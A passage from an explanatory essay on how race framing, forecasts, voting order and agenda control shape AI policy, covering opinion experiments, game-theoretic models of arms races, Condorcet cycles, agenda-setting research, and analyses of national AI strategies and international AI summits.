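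The third, balanced statement described the future as uncertain and raised the share by 4 points. Either the uncertainty or the statement's mention of harms, which the optimistic one omitted, could have made people want more regulation. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) similarly found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.

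GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, studied the idea of a race in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). It asked Americans about investing more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened an arms race, and about cooperating with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantages. Before answering, some people read a call to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, or the same warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to use AI for the good of all.

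Only the Musk version had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with more military investment, by 27 per cent on GovAI's estimate, but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. The Hawking version contained the same warning, so the result may depend on details of the text. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of talking about a race, because everyone, including the comparison group, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning".

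Polls suggest that people can see AI as a race and still want rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's picture of a competition for AI dominance. Yet most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules when asked to choose, even if China might take the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Similarly, in a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still backed five proposals to regulate AI and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. These polls had no comparison group that had heard nothing about a race, so they can't show how much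 framing AI as a race reduces support for regulation.

### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer to testing the effect of a rival. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, repeated a version of the question but varied the context. He wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rose in several contexts that presented the weapons as more necessary. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a talk he gave, published in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that in one such context people's moral qualms disappeared when they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons.

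Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the hypothetical situations Horowitz used favoured the weapons. This is a good reason not to treat Horowitz's higher figures as the public's true opinion, since situations in which the weapons misidentified civilians or an adversary had accepted a ban might have moved people the other way. But the objection does not undermine Horowitz's narrower finding that many people's opposition depends on the circumstances.

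A frightening name seems to affect opinion less than a claim about what adversaries are doing. Carpenter tested the label "killer robots", which critics had called a scare tactic, and reported on Duck of Minerva that it did not make people more hostile to the weapons. She and Kevin Young later ran an experiment on science fiction, which they describe on the politics site Good Authority. Their 2018 paper found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that reminding the keenest viewers of such films increased their opposition. Cultural references can therefore affect opinion, but mainly among people who already know them well.

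### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

A forecast can change what people do without changing what they want. Depositors who expect a bank to fail have a reason to withdraw their money before others do, and if enough of them withdraw, a sound bank can collapse even though none of them wanted it to. Similarly, a ministry that expects AI agents to take over casework may stop training caseworkers. By 2030 it may have nobody else to do the work, and the forecast will have come true partly because the ministry believed it.

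A simple game shows when this can happen between rivals. Two countries must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a dangerous AI system or refrain. The numbers are invented payoffs for one country, where higher is better, and the other country faces the same payoffs.

| | The other country restrains itself | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
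| **This country builds** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in this country's view, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds.

At *p* = 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and building 2.7. At 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and building 2.6. A report that lowers a government's confidence in its rival from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore changes its best choice from restraint to building, although it still likes mutual restraint most. If the other government loses confidence in the same way, both countries build and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each will also see the other building and conclude that the pessimistic report was right. A drop of this size changes the choice only near the threshold. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85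 would leave both countries restrained, and one from 0.5 to 0.4 would leave both building.

Suppose that building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. Building is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Even a country that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by building, since it gets 5 instead of 4. Both countries end up with 2, as before, but this time the forecast isn't the cause and reassurance wouldn't help. They would have to change the payoffs. For example, if inspections and sanctions reduced a lone builder's payoff by 2, it would fall back to 3, and the better choice would again depend on how much each country trusted the other.

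Between these cases, the confidence a country needs rises with the reward for building alone. If that reward, *B*, is less than 4, restraint is best when *p* is above 2/(6 − *B*). At *B* = 3.5, a country must be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. If it thinks building alone is so dangerous that *B* is only 1, anything above 40 per cent is enough, and the report that lowered *p* from 0.7 to 0.6 would not change its choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a more elaborate model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It cites expert statements, government action and opinion surveys as signs that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, which leaves more room for cooperation.

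### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and can bring about the race it describes. In the game, such talk could start a race in two ways. "China will never slow down" lowers *p*. "Whoever gets there first will dominate for good" raises *B*, which may do more lasting harm, because a government that believes this claim has no reason to hold back even if it trusts its rival completely.

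American officials have heard both messages. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the United States should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The quotation shows how a politician used the argument, but not that Congress would have passed stricter laws without the race narrative.

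The reply is that the rivalry comes first and the rhetoric only describes it. On this view, the United States and China already had opposed interests and much to gain from leading, so building alone was always worth 5. The timing gives this some support, because the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The ideas that Transformer describes as spreading afterwards can't have started that policy. But those ideas may still have extended it, and politicians and commentators had already been talking about an AI race for years.

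The two explanations predict different behavior from a government that is confident its rival is holding back. If mistrust drives the race, the government should hold back too, but if the prize drives the race, it will build anyway. Horowitz's finding about adversaries can't show which explanation is right, because building is the best response to a rival who builds in both versions of the game. GovAI's experiment can't either, since all its participants read that a race had begun. A useful experiment would tell some officials that inspectors had confirmed a rival's restraint, then ask whether they would still build. The same question applies to a company that justifies its work by pointing to less careful competitors, as Anthropic has done.

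It is also uncertain whether alarming talk lowers trust. The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which some participants imagined having to decide whether to launch a military strike against an AI-related threat. They put the chance that the United States and China would mutually pause AI development within a century at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among people who had not read the scenario. The evidence for an effect across all the questions was weak (*p* = 0.04, meaning a 4 per cent chance of a result at least this strong if the scenario had no effect). The low starting point may matter more than the change. If officials are as pessimistic as these participants, their trust is already far below the two-thirds that restraint requires in the first game, so a gloomier document would not change their choice.

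## How can the order of options decide which one survives?

The experiments described so far changed what people wanted or expected. Procedure can change a group's decision even when its members' wishes and expectations stay the same, because it determines which options they compare and which they never see.

### Options that never reach the table

Many American political scientists of the 1950s studied power by looking at who got their way in contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses people who keep a matter from coming up. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the meeting comes. He may fear seeming disloyal or being the only dissenter, or he may think that nothing would change. A researcher who relied on the minutes would find no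 dispute and conclude that the faculty was content. Bachrach and Baratz later called the practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making."

Nondecisions are hard to observe. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control of the agenda from a general bias in a community's values and procedures, and that their approach does not help empirical research. The same problem arises when an AI strategy omits a moratorium. An official may have struck it out, everyone may have assumed ministers would refuse, or nobody may have thought of it, and the published text looks the same in each case. Drafts and consultation responses can help distinguish these cases. If forty organisations asked for a moratorium and the list of options doesn't include one, officials at least had the chance to consider it.

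To learn how issues get onto the agenda, John Kingdon conducted about 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, policies and politics develop largely independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists meanwhile refine their favourite proposals, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which may soon close.

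Options can therefore drop out without anyone suppressing them. Suppose an AI agent wrongly stops thousands of benefit payments and ministers want to act within a week. A trade association has already drafted and costed a rule on audits. Others want to return the work to human caseworkers, but nobody has worked out how to recruit them, so ministers will probably debate the audit rule.

### Three orders, three winners

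The order of voting can decide the result even when every option is under consideration. Suppose three equally sized blocs of states, with preferences invented for this example, must choose by majority vote between a treaty (T), a non-binding text (N) and the status quo (S).

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | N | S |
| B | N | S | T |
| C | S | T | N |

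Bloc C would rather have no new rules. If there are to be some, it prefers a treaty that binds its rivals to a non-binding text, which it expects them to ignore.

In head-to-head votes, blocs A and C choose T over N, A and B choose N over S, and B and C choose S over T. Each option loses to one of the others, a pattern called a majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

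A chair can hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third. If she starts with T and N, T wins and then loses to S. If she starts with N and S, N wins and then loses to T. If she starts with S and T, S wins and then loses to N. The option she holds back for the last vote always wins, and each time a real majority supports it.

So far the blocs have voted for whichever option they prefer in each vote, without looking ahead. Suppose instead that they know one another's rankings and that the chair puts T against N first. Bloc A can see that T would win this vote but then lose to S, which is A's worst outcome. If A votes for N instead, even though it prefers T, N wins the first vote and then beats S. Similar reasoning changes the result of the other two orders.

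| First vote | Second vote | Winner if the blocs don't look ahead | Winner if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T against N | Winner against S | S | N |
| N against S | Winner against T | T | S |
| S against T | Winner against N | N | T |

The chair can still get any result she likes from voters with foresight, but she needs a different order.

Her power depends on the cycle. If bloc C ranked S first, N second and T third, N would beat both other options and win under all three orders, with or without foresight. Anyone who claims that the order of votes decided an outcome therefore needs to know how the participants ranked every option, which voting records rarely show.

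### How far can a chair lead a group?

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that cycles are almost unavoidable under majority rule when options differ in two or more respects, as rules on AI might differ in both scope and legal force. If voters don't look ahead, a chair who knows their preferences can then lead them from almost any starting point to almost any other through a series of majority votes. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends this result to a much wider range of preferences and shows that the votes can end at an option that everyone likes less than some other available one.

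Adding a fourth option to the invented example shows how this can happen. Let W be a watered-down version of the non-binding text, N. Bloc A ranks the options T, N, W, S. Bloc B ranks them N, W, S, T, and bloc C ranks them S, T, N, W. The chair begins with N and puts T against it, and T wins. She then puts S against T, and S wins. When she puts W against S, blocs A and B vote for W. The group ends up with W, although all three blocs prefer N, the option the chair began with.

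*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a vote in Charles Plott and Michael Levine's flying club on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine, who had preferences of their own, designed an agenda that broke the decision into a series of questions, each of which eliminated some of the remaining fleets. The club chose the kind of fleet Plott and Levine wanted.

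One meeting can't show that a different agenda would have produced a different fleet, so they also ran laboratory experiments. They gave participants preferences by paying them according to which option their group chose, and varied the agenda. The groups' choices usually followed the agenda.

Splitting a decision into questions gives a chair another way to influence the outcome, because members must vote between sets of options before they know which option in each set would survive. Plott and Levine assumed that some people vote for the set containing their favourite option, some vote against the set containing their least favourite, and others vote for the set that is better on average.

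This can defeat even an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. In the version of the three-bloc example without a cycle, bloc C ranks the options S, N, T, and a majority prefers N to either alternative. If the chair first asks delegates to choose between a compromise (N) and a clear decision for or against a treaty, blocs A and C, whose favourites are T and S, vote for a clear decision. This eliminates N, and S then beats T. A could have saved N by voting for the compromise if it had realised that the treaty would lose.

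Plott and Levine claimed only that an agenda can control a decision "within a range of circumstances", and they did not yet know where that range ends. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes some of the limits on McKelvey's result. The chair must know how everyone ranks the options, and voters must be willing to switch to a proposal they barely prefer. Moving a group away from the centre of its members' views can also take an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

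How hard this is depends on how close the group comes to having a single centre. With two issues, each voter's ideal outcome is a point on a plane. Feld and colleagues consider every line that leaves no more than half of these points on either side. If all these lines cross at one point, that outcome beats every other, and each successful proposal must be closer to it than the last. Otherwise, the smallest circle that touches all the lines, called the yolk, measures how much freedom the chair has. If the yolk is small, she can lead the group outward only slowly.

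Procedure also limits the chair. British and American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo into the final vote, so any new option must beat it. In the original three-bloc example, N is the only option that a majority prefers to S, so a chair who follows this rule can't get a treaty with any voting order, whether or not the blocs look ahead. The best she can do is offer only her favorite among the options that beat the status quo.

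### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what happens when only one person or body can make a proposal. In its standard case, a school board asks residents to approve a budget, which they can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law, called the reversion point.

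Suppose spending can range from 0 to 10, and each voter wants it as close as possible to some ideal level. The median voter, who has equal numbers on either side of her, wants 5, and the board wants as much as it can get. If the reversion point is 2, rejecting the proposal would leave spending 3 below her ideal. She will accept anything up to 3 above it, so the board can propose 8 and win. If the reversion point is 4, rejection would leave spending only 1 below her ideal, so the board can get no more than 6.

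If the median voter prefers 5 and the reversion point *r* is below that, the highest proposal that can pass is 5 + (5 − *r*), or 10 − *r*. The worse the reversion point is for the median voter, the higher the proposal she will accept. If *r* is 5 or more, no increase can pass.

As a result, a higher guaranteed budget can, oddly, lead to a lower final one. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended partly on its finances in 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low fallback would spend more. They also doubted a reform then before Congress, which was meant to cut waste by requiring every federal programme to justify its budget from zero every five years. If rejecting an agency's request leaves it with nothing, legislators who want the agency to survive may approve a larger budget than they would like.

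The proposer's advantage disappears if others can make counterproposals. Someone could then propose 5, which would beat both 8 and the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the law fixes the reversion point and that voters know what it is. Readers of a policy document often have to rely on its writer to tell them what will happen if they refuse.

Suppose the true reversion point is 4, but a briefing persuades the median minister that it is 2, perhaps by forecasting that public services will break down without AI agents. She will now accept a rollout of up to 8, instead of up to 6. A rollout at 8 would leave her 3 away from her ideal, when refusing would have left her 1 away. The "2030 baseline" in the invented paragraph on AI agents could have the same effect if ministers read it as a forecast of what rejecting the plan would bring.

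### When everyone must agree

Romer and Rosenthal studied majority votes, but under a consensus rule, the participant who wants the least change sets the limit. Suppose 0 stands for no new rules on autonomous weapons and 10 for a complete ban, and the reversion point is 0. One reluctant state wants 1 and all the others want 9. The reluctant state is as far from its ideal at 2 as at 0, so it will block anything above 2, however many states want 9. Under majority rule, the others could adopt 9.

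The order of the options makes little difference here, since no order can make the reluctant state accept a 5. The chair can still choose between, say, 1 and 2. States that want 9 should accept 2, because it is closer to their goal than 0, unless they fear that a weak agreement now would make a strong one harder to get later.

The limit can rise if failure no longer means 0. Suppose the other states could make rules at 4 in another forum, and those rules would affect the reluctant state as much as rules it had agreed to. Failure would then leave that state 3 from its ideal, so it would accept anything up to 4 to keep the talks in the current forum. It might also accept more in exchange for a concession on another subject, which a model with one scale leaves out. And if the text is vague, some governments may read it as a 2 and others as a 5, so they can all agree to it without settling the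 matter.

Consensus also lets a state hold up the agenda before delegates reach any of the options, as Russia did at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. Russia later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

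### Reading, discussion and voting

The order in which options are put to a vote can change the outcome even when every voter is alert and unbiased. The order of options on a page can only influence which ones get attention, since readers can turn to any part of a document.

Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, measured the effect of list order using a weekly email of new economics papers from the American National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The email went to more than 23,000 subscribers and listed about 20 papers in a typical week. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper and was unrelated to most signs of quality that Feenberg and colleagues could check. Being listed first raised a paper's views by 33 per cent, downloads by about 30 per cent and later citations by 27 per cent. The last paper listed also got more views and downloads,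 but no clear increase in citations.

Feenberg and colleagues think the large advantage of first place fits skimming, where busy people look at a few prominent entries and move on, better than fatigue. They also found some sign of fatigue, where readers gradually lose interest as they go down the list. The estimated advantage was bigger in longer lists and smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time. The effect on views and downloads was only slightly smaller among readers with university email addresses, so expertise gave little protection. The NBER has since randomised the order, which gives every paper the same chance of coming first but does not stop readers from favouring whichever one does.

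The citation result is striking because citing a paper takes more effort than clicking on it. But choosing what to read from 20 abstracts differs from choosing between three options in a short briefing, which a minister can easily read in full. The finding applies better to long lists, such as an annex of forty recommendations or a summary of consultation responses.

When a committee discusses items one after another, each decision can affect the next. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) studied panels of senior staff who chose research and development projects at a professional services firm. The firm ordered the projects by surname, by application number or at random, and neither the panel nor the applicants knew which method it had used. A project that followed a funded one was less likely to be funded, and the effect was stronger later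 in the meeting.

There are several possible reasons. Panel members may think two good projects in a row unlikely, as gamblers expect tails after heads. An average project may look poor beside an excellent one, or members may feel that they have already spent enough on projects of that kind. Inexperienced members may still be working out what standard to apply. Criscuolo and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern in decisions on asylum claims and loans, and in baseball umpires' calls. They argue that a panel can't be relied on to correct a bias that most of its members share, which fits what Banuri and colleagues found when economists worked in pairs.

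The panel could fund one project without rejecting the next, so the projects were not rivals in the way that T, N and S are. The finding suggests that when a government board reviews AI systems one by one, a system's chances depend partly on what came before it. If the order is random, this favours neither adoption nor refusal overall. But an official who controls the order could improve a system's chances by placing it straight after one she expects the board to reject.

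Discussion order has a more direct effect when each item ends in a binding decision. Suppose safeguards come last, as in the invented paragraph on AI agents, and ministers have £100 million to spend. If they considered everything together, they would spend £60 million on rollout and £40 million on safeguards. But if they decide on rollout first, they may approve £85 million because the plan looks like good value, which leaves £15 million for safeguards. Ministers can easily go back to the first page of a briefing, but reopening a supplier's contract in June that they signed in March may mean paying a penalty.

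## How do governments' AI strategies and summits present AI's arrival as settled?

Governments often publish an AI strategy before they write the laws and budgets that carry it out. An option the strategy omits may therefore never come to a vote. Several researchers have examined what these strategies contain, at first by close reading and more recently with software.

### What researchers found in the strategies

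Bareis and Katzenbach read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between July 2017 and June 2021. They grouped recurring themes and worked out how the groups fit into one story. In their account, all four governments first describe AI as a break with history or as the next industrial revolution. The governments then point to rivals. A German strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow", and the US Defense Department wrote that "failure to adopt AI" would leave it with systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people". Finally, the governments describe the details of that future as uncertain, which gives national leaders something to decide.

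The first step is the claim that AI is inevitable. The second is the claim that AI is necessary, meaning that a country that declines it will suffer. The second claim implies that a country could decline, so readers can ask how much harm declining would do. Bareis and Katzenbach treat both claims as parts of one inevitable path, but some of their quotations fit that reading poorly. The Chinese plan's statement that AI "will profoundly change human society" is an unqualified prediction. But Donald Trump said only that new technologies "could improve" almost every part of life, and President Macron, after announcing that the revolution was already happening, said "we have to choose".

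The four governments also disagreed about what AI is for. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethics, France human flourishing, the United States free enterprise, and China public services and social control. Bareis and Katzenbach call these visions sociotechnical imaginaries, meaning shared pictures of a desirable future that tie a technology to a way of organising society. They also draw on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about technology attract money and allies. Once a government has made such a promise, it comes under pressure to deliver, and an option can become a requirement. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that AI strategies may lock countries into particular paths in this way. However, they did not trace what any government later spent or built, and a computing centre is hard to abandon regardless of how the government presented it.

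In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, the political scientist Inga Ulnicane (2022) looked for two frames, chosen in advance, in 49 documents from the European Union and the United States. Governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks published the documents from 2016 to 2018. In the first frame, AI is a source of growth and national competitiveness. In the second, it helps solve problems such as disease and climate change.

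Ulnicane had planned to study the controversy between the two frames but found no open controversy. The documents often used both frames side by side, promising growth and social progress without discussing when the two might conflict. Many also described regulation as a threat to competitiveness, though the European Commission presented its ethical and legal rules as an advantage. The Commission still warned that European industry "cannot miss the train", a metaphor that presents AI's arrival as settled and leaves Europe to choose only whether to take part.

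Ulnicane looked for common features and does not say how many of the 49 documents had each one. Her sample also includes critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute, so her findings describe a wider policy debate, not only official plans.

### Fear, hope and the people who write strategies

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied emotion in 22 strategies from 21 European countries, dated September 2017 to February 2020. They found that the strategies attach values such as fairness to AI, make it familiar, and then combine hope with fear to create urgency. The Czech strategy mentions that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Finland's says that AI is already part of readers' daily lives, since they ask Siri for advice. Belgium's says the technology "can set us free", then warns that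 the country is "at risk of falling behind".

These emotions depend on a forecast, because falling behind frightens only readers who believe that everyone else will keep moving. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that many passages present policy less as an open democratic question than as the management of something already under way.

Their study is unusual because it includes people who wrote strategies. One researcher took part in three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts. The interviewees said strategies were meant to legitimise later action by presenting AI development as inevitable and guided by values. One spoke of creating "a political mandate for action". Another recalled that in one country "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric". The interviews show that some of this wording was deliberate, though three are too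 few to establish how common such intentions are.

Bucher and colleagues also used VADER, a program that rates sentences as positive, negative or neutral from a word list and a few rules. Most sentences were neutral or positive, and most strategies had a smaller share of negative ones. These ratings are weak evidence about fear, because even a promise to fight crime and fraud contains many negative words. Italy's strategy stood out for its intensely negative passages, but it was one of four the researchers read in machine translation, which may have added some of the intensity.

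### Measuring frames with language models

Nearly all the documents in these three studies appeared before ChatGPT. Researchers can now use language models to cover newer strategies and many more countries. In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov applies these models to all available national strategies from 2017 to 2026, covering 86 countries. Zhumadilov uses the models to identify Entman's four elements (a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy), then measures how much emphasis each combination receives.

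In the preliminary results, most strategies combine several frames. The most common emphasis is on building national capacity, while concern about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology is concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. A capacity frame defines the problem as a shortage of resources such as skills and computers, so governments can take adoption for granted without calling it inevitable.

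Zhumadilov reports extensive checks by human coders, but the conference abstract gives no figure for how well they agreed with the models. The raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose people find an inevitability claim in 10 of 100 passages and a model finds none. They agree on 90 passages, although the model has missed every case. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

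In this example, a model that always answers "no" would agree with people 90 per cent of the time by chance alone, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0. Inevitability may be harder to code than most topics, since a phrase like "as agents are deployed" implies it without any word that marks it. Without agreement figures for each frame, results like these are more reliable evidence of which topics strategies cover than of what they presuppose.

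### Strategies are meant to promote something

A government usually writes an AI strategy because it has decided to promote AI, so enthusiasm in the text is expected, as it would be in a hydrogen strategy. The studies also overrepresent enthusiastic governments, because a government that sees little reason to promote AI has little reason to write a strategy. Nine countries in the region had not published one when Bucher and colleagues gathered their documents. A collection of strategies therefore can't show what governments in general believe.

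This objection explains the praise for AI better than it explains the determinism. A ministry can promote AI by arguing that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which readers can check in a way they can't check "We cannot miss the train." The objection also assumes that every reader of a strategy has already accepted the decision behind it. But Bucher and colleagues' interviewees were writing for companies, other ministries and the public, many of whom had not yet decided anything.

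None of the studies measured how readers responded, so they can't show that the framing changed what readers chose. Bucher and colleagues say this of their own study. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of AI's arrival worried Americans but didn't change which policies they supported, which is a reason not to assume that a strategy persuades people just because it sounds certain.

### Three current plans

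More recent plans use less of the language of destiny. The table compares two American texts with the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan.

| Text | Main assertion | What it takes for granted | What comes first | Is not adopting AI an option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States must win the AI race | Faster and wider adoption is good | Speeding up innovation | No, slow adoption is a problem to fix |
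| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Europe can become a leader in AI | More companies should use AI | Computing infrastructure | Not in the plan, though the AI Act bans some uses |
| US legislative recommendations, March 2026 | Congress should set one national policy | AI development will continue | Protecting children | Not for the country as a whole |

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the accompanying release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). Both statements treat the goal as settled, but neither claims that the outcome is inevitable. A country can lose a race, and the plan is based on the belief that policy will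 affect the result. Someone who wants a slower course has to challenge the idea of the race, because evidence that AI's progress is uncertain would not be enough.

The plan describes slow adoption of AI, especially in large established organisations, as a bottleneck. It lists distrust of the technology among the causes and proposes a "try-first" culture. A hospital may distrust a diagnostic tool for good reasons, but the plan treats such distrust as an obstacle to overcome. The plan also addresses risks, proposing research on controlling AI and testing of models for dangers to national security. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The order signals priorities but does not bind anyone, since agencies can work on all three at once.

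Later presidential orders keep the same frame. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) states that America "is in a race for global technology dominance". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. That credit implies that a government could choose to slow AI down.

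President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, issued in October 2023, had a more worried tone. It begins by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It then contrasts two kinds of use, responsible use that could solve urgent problems and irresponsible use that could worsen fraud and discrimination. At least in their opening lines, the two administrations differ more over how dangerous AI is than over whether declining it is possible.

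The European plan covers computing infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules, in that order. It treats the low share of European companies using AI, about 13.5 per cent, as a gap to close. A follow-up strategy in October 2025 asked organisations to take an "AI first" approach, which means considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, and weighing its risks and benefits. A company that considers AI and rejects it has still followed this approach. The American "try-first" approach is a stronger default, because an organisation starts using AI before it finds out whether AI suits it.

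The American recommendations of March 2026 put protections first. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists their seven areas as child protection, effects on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and federal preemption (overriding state laws). The section on communities seems to assume that the country needs more data centres, though it leaves open who pays for them. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the section's aim as making construction easier while shielding consumers from higher energy prices.

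The recommendations also openly narrow the options. ZwillGen notes the repeated phrases "Congress should" and "Congress should not". *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports warnings against vague standards, open-ended liability and differing state rules. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House wants no new regulatory bodies.

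Preemption would matter more than any of this wording because it would change the reversion point, meaning the rules that apply when Congress fails to agree. At present, those rules are state laws. If Congress overrode them and passed only weak rules of its own, later deadlock would leave the weak rules in place. The recommendations are not binding, and the preemption they propose is limited. A December 2025 executive order had instructed their drafters not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state could therefore still decline to use AI in its own offices, even if it lost some power over the companies that develop it.

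### From "safety" to "impact"

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and the names suggest a shift in focus from safety to action and impact. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, with safety, innovation and inclusivity as its themes, and companies made safety commitments there. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

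The summits' agendas changed along with their names. At Bletchley Park, four of the eight discussions on the first day were about risks, including misuse and loss of human control. Paris had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

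Even before the later summits, the Bletchley Park agenda assumed that AI development would continue. One session asked what frontier developers should do "to scale responsibly", which presupposes that they will scale. Eight months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The organisers must have known of this proposal, but no session title asked whether to pause. Delegates may still have raised it during the sessions.

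The later agendas also added questions that Bletchley Park had mostly left out, such as who has access to AI and how it affects jobs. For a country with few computers and no frontier company, these questions may be more useful than discussing the loss of control over systems built elsewhere. The change of title probably reflects the hosts' priorities and the wider range of countries taking part more than it caused anything. Governments' views were changing too, and in Paris neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

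### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump announced that American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to encourage the technology and claimed that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". In the same speech, he rejected international supervision of AI and compared safety warnings to warnings about climate change, according to *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

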